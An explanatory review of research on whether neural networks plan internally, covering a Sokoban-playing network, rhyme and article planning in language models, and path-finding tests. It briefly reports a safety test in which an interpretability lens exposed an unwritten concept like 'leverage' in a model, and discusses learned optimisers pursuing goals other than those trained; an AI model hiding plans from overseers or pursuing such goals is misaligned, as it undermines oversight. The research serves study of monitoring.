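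The reconstruction also helped the researchers fix a failure. With a new output stage that let it play on larger boards, the network could solve long zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 × 15. It failed on larger ones because the signal in its path channels faded as the route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2 enabled it to solve these levels on boards up to 25 × 25. A wrong account of the algorithm probably would not have led to such a simple fix.

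### Whether it is a learned optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work shows that there are learned optimisers that act in an environment, and that this network is one. They call it a "model organism", after the simple species that biologists study to learn about more complicated ones. *Pacing Outside the Box* had already offered the network to other researchers for this purpose. Its plans are easy to read, so researchers can use it to test methods for discovering what goal a network has.

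In their 2024 study, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that the network did not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. They had used a probe to look for a value for each plan, without success, and the levels where extra thinking time helped most were not those where A-star had to examine the most states.

The later work suggests why the probe failed. The strength of the arrows serves as both the plan and its score, so there may be no separate number to find. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the researchers call this "sort of a value function". That is a fair description, and the "sort of" is needed because the strength of the arrows isn't lower for longer routes. A true measure of value would be, since every step reduces the reward in training.

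In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one because its last stretch produced a stronger signal. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network normally prefers short routes only because they are usually complete sooner. It therefore selects for something other than what training rewarded, though in this game the difference does little harm.

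The network meets the definition of planning because it extends competing routes, weakens those that hit walls and keeps one that reaches a target. In the backtracking test, the network also abandons a promising route because of what it found at the end of it, and the chess studies lack such a case.

It is less clear whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The network's goal seems to be built into the filters that start routes at targets, and nobody has found a separate representation of the goal that could be swapped for another. The evidence for learned search is also strong for finding routes but incomplete for solving whole levels, because the network has only been shown to compare routes for a single box. Much of the difficulty in Sokoban is ordering the boxes so that they don't block one another,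 and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

Even if the label fits, it is little help in judging danger. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier network from the same line of research, which solves mazes by ruling out dead ends until only the path remains. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but says its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable systems. The Sokoban network solves a harder problem, but all its known goals still involve getting boxes onto targets.

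### What carries over to transformers

The Sokoban work shows that reinforcement learning can produce internal search without anyone programming it. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that has no recurrence and, like a transformer, passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers. So a network can probably form some kind of plan without recurrence. The work also suggests that if researchers looked for a separate "value" inside a transformer and didn't find one, that would be weak evidence that the transformer doesn't compare options.

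The particular algorithm is less likely to carry over to large transformers. The Sokoban network extends its routes by running the same filters repeatedly, and six thinking steps give it the equivalent of 54 more layers. A standard transformer doesn't reuse layers within a forward pass, so it would have to learn the extension rule separately in many of them. Attention might partly make up for this by linking distant squares in one step, whereas a filter reaches only neighbouring ones. A looped transformer would suit the algorithm better because it does reuse its layers.

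Language lacks the fixed grid that made the Sokoban network's plan easy to read, and a model trained only to predict text gets no reward for reaching a target. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer might learn a different algorithm.

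## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

A model trained only to predict text has no target like the Sokoban network's, but rhyming verse is a promising place to look for planning. The last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier line and make sense in its own line, and a writer who waits until the end of the line to choose it may find that no word does both.

### Why predicting the next token can reward preparation

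Because later positions draw on what earlier ones computed, a bad prediction of the 20th word can lead training to adjust the computations at all the earlier positions that contributed to it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the training signal as a double sum:

gradient = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ stands for the network's parameters as used at position i. All positions share the same parameters, so training adds together the adjustments from each position. The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while those with j > i train the network to compute things at position i that will help later predictions.

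A model may represent information that is useful later without having computed it for that purpose. Suppose a model has read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and is about to begin the next line with "His". If it works out "rabbit" now, even though that doesn't help it predict "His", it is preparing for later. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. But the model may also represent "hungry animal" because that helps it predict the next word, and this information may happen to be useful at later positions too. They call such information breadcrumbs.

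To measure how much preparation matters, they removed the terms with j > i, which they call myopic training. A myopic network can still use its earlier computations, but it hasn't been trained to make them useful later.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which a two-layer transformer received a random number x at each step. Usually it had to repeat x, but with probability p it had to add up sin(10x) for each of the previous ten numbers. That sum is hard to compute all at once but easy if every position has already stored its own sine. With ordinary training the network learned to store the sines, even when p was 1% and each sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Its scaled loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

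The effect was much weaker on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter network with GPT-2's design reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that small language models mostly compute features for the current token that also happen to help with later ones, and that larger models do more to prepare for later tokens.

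Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, although these models learned simple grammar about as well as normally trained ones. The two studies used different models, texts and methods. Rofin and colleagues' method removes part of the signal that teaches later positions how to read earlier ones. Wu and colleagues kept that signal, so some of the extra loss Rofin and colleagues found may not come from the lack of preparation.

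Rofin and colleagues identify a third reason for useful information to appear early. Because all positions share parameters, a computation learned for one position also runs at others. A circuit that finds a rhyme just before the end of a line might therefore produce the same rhyme at the start, even if training did not reward preparing it early. This matters for Wu and colleagues' suggestion that myopic models might be safer because everything they compute serves the next token. In Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, shared parameters helped myopic networks represent information before they needed it.

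Rofin and colleagues studied which internal features of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, best predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features that mainly affect the immediate next token contributed more than features that mainly affect later ones. They call this strong evidence that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning. That reading is reasonable for ordinary text, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues similarly found that models trained on artificial grammars prepare mainly for the next few tokens. But an average over ordinary text could easily miss planning that occurs only in unusual passages, such as verse.

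### The rabbit couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic, plans ahead when writing verse. When they asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before picking a last word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning.

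To trace the computation, the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude using 30 million features, units that each ideally respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or sound. They then mapped which features had led to "rabbit". The word "it" had activated features for its sound, which then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Both sets of features were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

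Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in Claude. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to suit it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also traced the word "like" in the original line to the planned "rabbit", which had activated features for making a comparison and so led to "like a".

This meets Hanna and Ameisen's requirement that a plan shape the steps leading to its goal. The representation of "rabbit" determined the last word and influenced the words before it. Of the tokens tested, the same change had an effect only at the line break.

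In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight that ended in "light", it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green".

That line makes sense but doesn't rhyme. Claude wrote towards the word it was given and did not reject it for breaking the rhyme. A system that checked candidate words for both sense and rhyme should sometimes have rejected such a word, although an artificially strong signal might override that check. The experiment is good evidence that Claude writes towards a target word, but much weaker evidence that it evaluates the word first.

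The 70% figure also doesn't measure how often Claude plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tool missed the features in the other poems or Claude sometimes writes without planning. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes. The imitation network is imperfect, and it takes Claude's attention patterns as given without explaining them. The experiments on Claude itself are therefore more convincing than the maps that led to them.

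### Steering open models towards another rhyme

Outside researchers can't repeat this work on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the model's parameters. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler test and applies it to 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The paper separates forward planning, in which the model represents something about a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

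They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight". To turn one family into another, they computed

s = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ight" lines − average activations for "-ing" lines)

and added s to the activations of a single token near the end of the first line. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters had followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with a line ending in "sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two versions share their first two words and then separate, well before the rhyme.

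Across the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models produced the original one without steering. Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on short answers to questions, where steering towards another noun could also change the "a" or "an" before it.

A second test measured backward planning without steering. Maar and colleagues removed the last word from second lines that the models had written, then showed each line to the model without the first line. If the model had been writing towards a rhyme, the remaining words should still make that rhyme easier to predict. All the models supplied a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. A shared topic could explain some of this, since a line about birds may lead to "sing" whether or not it has to rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore also designed the test to use second lines that follow the same first line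 but are steered towards a different rhyme.

They conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models and starts at about a billion parameters. That is a strong claim to base on two kinds of short text. But the behaviour doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, since the models include some trained only to predict text and others trained further to follow instructions. They also accept that rhyming needs only limited planning.

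A more serious difficulty is that the steering worked consistently at the last word of the first line, which also determines the sound the model has to match. If steering makes "wing" resemble a word ending in "-ight", even a model that improvises will try to end the next line with an "-ight" rhyme. A change in the final rhyme is therefore poor evidence of a plan. The changes in the middle of the line are better evidence, because they show that the required sound affects words that don't have to rhyme.

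### A stored rhyme that most models do not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether open models choose a rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiments used linear probes. In ordinary text, a probe trained to predict the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from overall word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately. They also did better than probes at later positions in the line, even though those were closer to the rhyme. This advantage grew with model size in all three model families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

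Ma and Rui then applied activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They chose five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", so that the sound changed but the meaning hardly did. They ran the "fright" version with some activations copied from the "fear" version and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". One successful completion ended with "that someone would appear". Copying activations from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the new rhyme.

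The table shows how often the rhyme changed when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position in every layer.

| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used its copy of the rhyme at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time, the last word mattered in the early layers and lost its influence around layer 30 of 62. The line break began to influence the rhyme at the same depth, and replacing it at layer 33 redirected 63% of completions (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the test used only five prompt pairs, whose success rates ranged from 40% to 90%. A separate test with steering vectors and far more prompts showed the same pattern.

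They traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the last word to the line break. Replacing what these heads had copied redirected 57% of completions, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the most effective layer. Replacing the outputs of only the top one, two or three heads did almost nothing, and replacing those of random sets of heads had no effect.

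In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes detected the rhyme at the line break, but changing the activations there had almost no effect. Probe results alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that these models store a plan there. The models seem instead to take the sound from the last word of the first line whenever they use it. Size alone can't explain the difference from Gemma-3-27B, because the Llama model is more than twice as large, and Ma and Rui don't know what sets Gemma apart.

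This contradicts Maar and colleagues less directly than it may seem. A model can let the required sound influence the middle of a line without choosing a particular word at the line break. Ma and Rui's listed prompts also supply the first three words of the second line, and they measure only the final rhyme. Their experiment locates the information that controls the rhyme, but it doesn't test whether a model chooses earlier words to lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen's couplet tests on Qwen-3 models also suggest that the two are different, since the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

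### A planned rhyme in a newer Claude model

Anthropic researchers returned to the question in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger and later model than 3.5 Haiku. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer they compute

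J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the activation at one position and h_final is the activation in the last layer at that position or a later one. The average covers a thousand varied prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual conversion to word scores gives a list of words that the model is disposed to write.

The model was given the first line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, its list of possible rhymes included "fight", and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The planned rhyme had therefore also affected the word before it.

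Planned rhymes do occur in a newer Claude model, but the paper gives only this one example and no success rate for rhymes. Also, only the word just before the rhyme changed, whereas the intervention on "rabbit" altered the structure of the whole line. The finding is valuable mainly because a different tool produced a similar result in a different model.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to a decision. The prompt described a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, with a latest result that had made the model happy or sad. It also instructed the model to consider repeating or switching its choice. The lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping these representations reversed the choice. The model was using an abstract strategy to pick an action. But the prompt had named both strategies, and the model had to react to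 a past outcome without predicting a future one.

The lens could help overseers detect plans that a model doesn't write down. In safety tests, it showed words such as "leverage" that weren't in the model's output. However, the basic version can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Rabbit" is an easy case, and a plan with several conditions and steps would be much harder to recognise from a list of words.

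### An abstract target without an outside world

A rhyme is an abstract target, like a subgoal in Kobayashi and colleagues' grid world. The ending "-ight" fits many words, and even a specific target like "rabbit" doesn't determine the words before it.

Choosing a rhyme before writing the line is a much weaker example of choosing actions by their consequences than deciding how to reach a station. A traveller has to predict traffic, locked gates and other things she doesn't control. A model writing a couplet produces every word itself, and nothing outside the text can interfere. Apart from the randomness in how a program picks tokens, the model needs to predict only its own writing, usually less than a line ahead. A model could be very good at this and still be unable to foresee how a person or a computer system would respond to it.

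No one has shown that these models choose between rhymes by comparing the lines each would lead to. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, but the model may have chosen "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot. A better test would include a rhyme that suits the topic but can't end any line of the required length or form. If the model evaluates its candidates, that rhyme should become active at first, then weaken as a workable one replaces it. Blocking whatever signal weakened the first rhyme should bring it back, as changing the signal near the wall did in the Sokoban network.

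The target also lasts only as long as the task. The user asks for a couplet, the first line sets the rhyme sound, and "rabbit" is no longer needed once the model finishes the second line. These experiments support the premise that training can reward planning, at least over a few words, but they give no sign that the model had a goal before the poem or carries one into the next conversation.

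## Planned words in Qwen-3 models of different sizes

Studies of rhyme disagree partly because they count different things as planning. Hanna and Ameisen proposed a strict definition and applied it to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They found that planning was more common in larger models, but the plans that worked reliably extended only one word beyond the next word.

### A definition with two conditions

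Under this definition, a language model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that does two things:

1. It causes the model to write that word later, with at least one other token in between. This is forward planning.
2. It causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit. This is backward planning.

Neither condition requires the model to compare one possible word with another.

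Both conditions are causal, so Hanna and Ameisen don't accept evidence from probes alone. They tested this using an experiment by Zhichen Dong and colleagues, who had treated successful probing as a sign of planning. A model is given the first sentence of a children's story and has to add a sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe uses the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of four common animals the model will choose. In Llama-3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

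Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that last token with activations from a story that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept its original one. The wording before the animal also didn't suit one animal in particular. For example, one sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" describe many animals.

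The experiment shows that a probe can predict a later word from activations that mostly don't control it. It doesn't prove that no plan existed, because a model could have recomputed its original choice from the rest of the prompt, which the replacement left intact.

### From "financial records" to "an"

To find representations that do control the output, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. A transcoder resembles the imitation network that Lindsey and colleagues trained for Claude. It learns to reproduce the output of one of the model's feed-forward networks from a large set of features (163,840 per layer here), of which only a few are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. In symbols,

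z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

where h is the input to the feed-forward network, z lists the strength of every feature, and the other terms are learned. To test a feature, researchers change its strength, which turns z into z′, and add W_dec · (z′ − z) to the real network's output.

In the main example, the prompt gives one completed sentence about a biologist and then continues, "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the computation runs roughly as follows:

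1. The description activates features for accounting and accountants.
2. These activate features that make the beginning of the word, "acc", more likely.
3. Both groups help to activate features that make "an" more likely than "a".
4. The model writes "an", and can then write "accountant".

The accounting features seem to represent the word whether or not the model is planning to write it.

Next-token training directly rewards working out the noun before choosing the article. About 23% of the test examples need "an". When "an" is correct, a model that did not use the noun and always gave "an" a probability of 0.23 would have a loss of −ln 0.23, or about 1.47. A model that had worked out "accountant" and gave "an" a probability of 0.95 would have a loss of about 0.05. Wu and colleagues would probably call the early representation of "accountant" a breadcrumb, because it helps predict the very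 next word. Hanna and Ameisen call it a plan because it also determines a later word. The two groups can therefore disagree about how common planning is while agreeing about what models compute.

### Which models choose the right article

The test has 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The correct article is "a" for 353 of them and "an" for the other 105. A model that always wrote "a" would score 77%, so Hanna and Ameisen report results for the two articles separately. Models of every size did well on "a". The table shows the results for "an".

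| Model size (parameters) | Choice of "an" | Active features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never; always writes "a" | Very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, more often at 8 billion | Many when right, notably fewer when wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Many, whether right or wrong |

Not knowing the noun doesn't fully explain the smaller models' failures. Given the correct article, they generally predicted the noun with more than 60% accuracy. A second task separates knowledge from planning more clearly. The model reads that there were five dogs and four of them left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". The small models usually wrote "are" but still got the number right, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. Models with 8 billion parameters or more chose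 the right verb every time.

Two interventions tested whether the noun features affect the article. When a model had answered correctly, setting these features to zero made the right article less likely. When it had answered wrongly, multiplying them by five made the right article much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. The medium-sized models therefore seem to have a working connection from the noun features to the article, but often don't activate those features strongly enough to use it.

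Both interventions affected "an" and left "a" almost unchanged. Most nouns take "a", so a model can write it by default without having planned the noun. It needs the plan only when the noun takes "an".

### Ruling out a direct link

These results could have a simpler explanation. The vector that an "accountant" feature adds to the residual stream might happen to resemble the vector for "an". If other features were already making both "a" and "an" more likely, this resemblance could lead the model to choose "an" without any intermediate step.

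Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding every other feature fixed, so the noun features could affect the output only directly. Removing them then harmed the answer much less, and amplifying them worsened the answer as often as it improved it. Most of their influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those that favour "an".

Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1". They also amplified the noun features in unrelated stories, where the models often wrote the noun but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. This is more evidence against a direct link, and it shows that a noun feature doesn't automatically prepare the words before the noun. It may do so only where the context already calls for an article.

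Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether "the" is "el" or "la", no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few planning features. Chinese nouns require particular measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test of only ten sentences, replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the expected measure word between 20% and 52% of the time, depending on the model.

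### Steering towards a rhyme without preparing for it

The article tasks require the model to look only one word past the article. To test whether models plan further ahead, Hanna and Ameisen had five Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets on 43 topics. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme.

Its features suggest that it usually leaves the rhyme until late. After the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features for approaching the end of a line of verse became active. These caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and copy features for the "-ayed" sound, which led to "laid". When the researchers amplified the end-of-line features too early, most models rhymed more than two words too soon. When they suppressed them, the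 models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly. (The smallest model was an exception.)

The next experiment tested both conditions of the definition. At the end of the first line, the researchers reversed the features for that line's rhyme sound and amplified those for a sound from another couplet. The largest model then ended its second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below its usual 60%. This is forward planning, because changing the representation early changed the rhyme several words later.

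To test backward planning, the researchers took the second lines the model wrote with and without this steering and removed the last word from each. They then had the model finish both versions while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared the steered line for the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely after the steered line, but it was about equally likely after either.

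Steering changed the middle of the line, and in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters it changed the wording earlier than ordinary random sampling did. But the new wording didn't make the new rhyme fit better, so the second condition was not met. Steering failed more often than it succeeded, so it was too weak to have hidden a benefit from good preparation.

Maar and colleagues, whose models included Qwen-3, reached a more positive conclusion from their test with the first line removed, but in that test a shared topic can also point to the right rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen isolated the effect of the intermediate words better by giving the model the same first line and the same steering each time. However, their rule for finding rhyme features missed some, so they may have altered only part of a plan.

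The researchers did find signs of short plans. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", became active before the phrase "in the night". When they amplified such features in simple stories, one sentence about a girl following a cat became "She saw a cat in the night". Larger models more often adapted the preceding words to fit the target word, but only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained that word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

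### Separate mechanisms for separate tasks

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn planning piecemeal. In each successful case, features for a later word activate features that prepare for it. But a model that can do this for articles may not do it for couplets. Whether it learns to plan for a task depends on its capacity, the task's difficulty, and how much planning would reduce its training loss. Couplets are much rarer in English text than articles before nouns.

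They suggest that backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn. The model needs a representation of the goal and separate mechanisms for preparing the text in each kind of context. It may learn these only after it has used up easier ways to reduce its loss.

Ordinary training may also protect a model from the consequences of planning badly, because each prediction follows the training text rather than the model's own earlier predictions. This is called teacher forcing. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the next prediction still follows "an". When the model generates text itself, it must continue from the "a", so it has to choose another noun or make a grammatical mistake. Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan.

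This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an", and the instruction-trained models were much better at choosing "is". Neither result isolates the effect of a model learning from its own outputs.

### Planning and improvising in the same model

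In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) report that Google's Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from another family, can plan in some programming tasks. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which, much like transcoders, break a network's activations into simpler parts. They counted a feature as planning if it favoured a word that the model would write later, and if suppressing it changed the next token, removed the later word and changed at least one token between them.

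Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" when given the "grab it" couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used with Claude 3.5 Haiku. No features met both requirements. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the model combined cues from the sound of "grab it" and the idea of having to do something. A good rhyme is not evidence of planning, because improvising can also produce one.

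On 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, the method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. Some cases were too ambiguous to label, for instance because suppressing a feature turned the program into nonsense. In one planned task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature favouring "1" was active eleven tokens before the model wrote that number. Suppressing the feature made the model close a bracket instead of writing a comma, and the resulting program failed its tests.

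Meeting the requirements doesn't fully establish a plan in this case. The "1" can't appear once the bracket closes, so suppressing a feature that mainly encouraged the comma would also make the "1" disappear. The test also checks only that the intermediate tokens change, not that they suit the later token. Hanna and Ameisen's couplets show that changed wording alone would not satisfy their second condition.

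The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had two competing targets, and suppressing the one that led to a wrong formula produced the right formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines planning that already exists. The sample is small, and they chose tasks that the instruction-trained version could solve, so its perfect score was guaranteed. The planned tasks may also have been harder than the improvised ones.

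If these findings are right, a 2-billion-parameter model can prepare for a token eleven places ahead in code, while a Qwen-3 model of similar size can't choose "an" before "accountant". Planning doesn't begin at one particular model size, which fits the view that models learn it task by task.

### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that the task matters. They trained small transformers, compressed their activations into short codes, and measured how much the codes for the prompt revealed about the codes for later predictions:

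I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

This quantity, mutual information, is zero if knowing one code doesn't help to predict the other. On an artificial grammar, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In another task, the network had to find a path between two points on a graph. For short paths, the prompt's activations instead contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as they might if the network worked backwards from the goal.

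Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. When a network trained on next-token prediction found one correct path, its activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths the ratio was only 1.45, and the network solved 60% of the problems instead of 92%.

The network therefore kept some information about a path it didn't use, which the Qwen-3 experiments don't test for. But this information could be left over from finding any route at all, because the network has to identify which points lead to the goal, and points on both correct paths do. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured associations and didn't intervene, so their results can't show that the network compared the two paths.

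### What a trend up to 14 billion parameters can tell us

The Qwen-3 results give a reason to expect more planning in larger models, but they don't show how much more. The 14-billion-parameter model already scores close to the maximum on the article task, so the task is of little use for measuring further improvement. Couplets leave plenty of room for improvement, but backward planning on them was weak at every size. There were no transcoders for the 32-billion-parameter model, so Hanna and Ameisen could test its behaviour but not trace its circuits.

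Other studies suggest that different parts of planning develop at different rates as models get larger. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations on the last word of a first line, the share of Qwen-3 couplets that took the new rhyme rose from 1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 63% at 14 billion, and was higher still at 32 billion. Replacing the activations at the line break never changed more than 7%. Larger Qwen-3 models therefore follow a rhyme better, but they do not start to use the rhyme information that probes find at the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B, which was not the largest model tested, used that information, so size is not the only cause.

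In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for a stored rhyme in four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it.

Besides differing in size, commercial models may have had much more reinforcement learning than the Qwen-3 models, which could increase planning faster than the Qwen-3 trend suggests. But a model could plan for more tasks without making longer plans. A larger model might learn hundreds of short, separate tricks and still be unable to plan a paragraph.

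Piecemeal planning supports the premise in the argument about dangerous agency that training can reward planning, but it counts against the premise that the resulting planner is general, at least at these model sizes. In all these tasks the target comes from the prompt, and nothing suggests that the model has a goal of its own. But piecemeal planning would be harder to monitor than general planning, because finding the mechanism for one task wouldn't reveal the mechanisms for other tasks. Hanna and Ameisen recommend watching for latent planning as models grow, but their method needs transcoders, and few exist for large open models.

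## Path-finding tests of how many steps a transformer can plan unseen

Researchers can't easily tell how many steps of planning a word in ordinary text requires, because the context may offer a shortcut to it. Path-finding puzzles avoid this problem. Researchers can build a puzzle that takes exactly five steps to solve, have a model answer without written reasoning, and check whether it does better than guessing. Results range from complete failure on tiny puzzles to near-perfect accuracy on puzzles that take 20 steps, and much of the difference comes from how researchers trained the models.

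### A star with equal branches

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced a puzzle that several later studies adopted. It uses a star graph, which has a start point and several branches of equal length. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, the start, and a target at the tip of one branch. It then has to write the path from the start to the target. In this small example, the start is 7 and the target is 5:

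```
      4 - 9 - 2
    /
  7 - 1 - 8 - 5
    \
      6 - 3 - 0
```

The model never sees the picture. It sees only "3–0, 7–1, 9–2, 8–5, 7–6, 4–9, 7–4, 1–8, 6–3; start 7; target 5".

The right first step is 1, but the connections near the start don't show this, because 4, 1 and 6 each have one connection back to 7 and one leading away from it. A model working forwards would have to trace all three branches to see which ends at 5. Working backwards is easier, because only 8 connects to 5, the other connection from 8 leads to 1, and 1 connects to the start. After the first step, the model has no more choices to make.

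The labels change at random from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising them doesn't help. A model that can't trace a branch can only guess among the points next to the start, so with k branches it will be right 1/k of the time.

### How copying can crowd out planning

A common criticism of language models is that small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of a mistake at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this criticism assumes training has produced an accurate predictor. They argue that on some tasks training never produces one, because teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every training step.

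Teacher forcing turns the example into three separate exercises:

1. Given the puzzle and "7", predict 1.
2. Given the puzzle and "7, 1", predict 8.
3. Given the puzzle and "7, 1, 8", predict 5.

Only the first exercise requires looking ahead. In the other two, the model can find the connection that leads from the last number and copy the number at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's face.

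The model quickly learns to copy, and the loss on the later tokens falls to almost nothing, so those tokens no longer train it to trace the branch back from its tip. It has to learn the whole backward trace from the loss on the first step alone. With five branches, a model that guesses evenly has a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61, on that token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan give an informal reason why this is so hard. Suppose the trace takes l lookups, and for each one training has to find the right operation among C candidates. It then faces

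C × C × … × C = Cˡ

combinations. With ten candidates and five lookups, there are 100,000. A combination with four right operations and one wrong one ends at an arbitrary point, so it does no better than guessing. Training therefore gets no credit for being nearly right, and has no gradual path to the solution.

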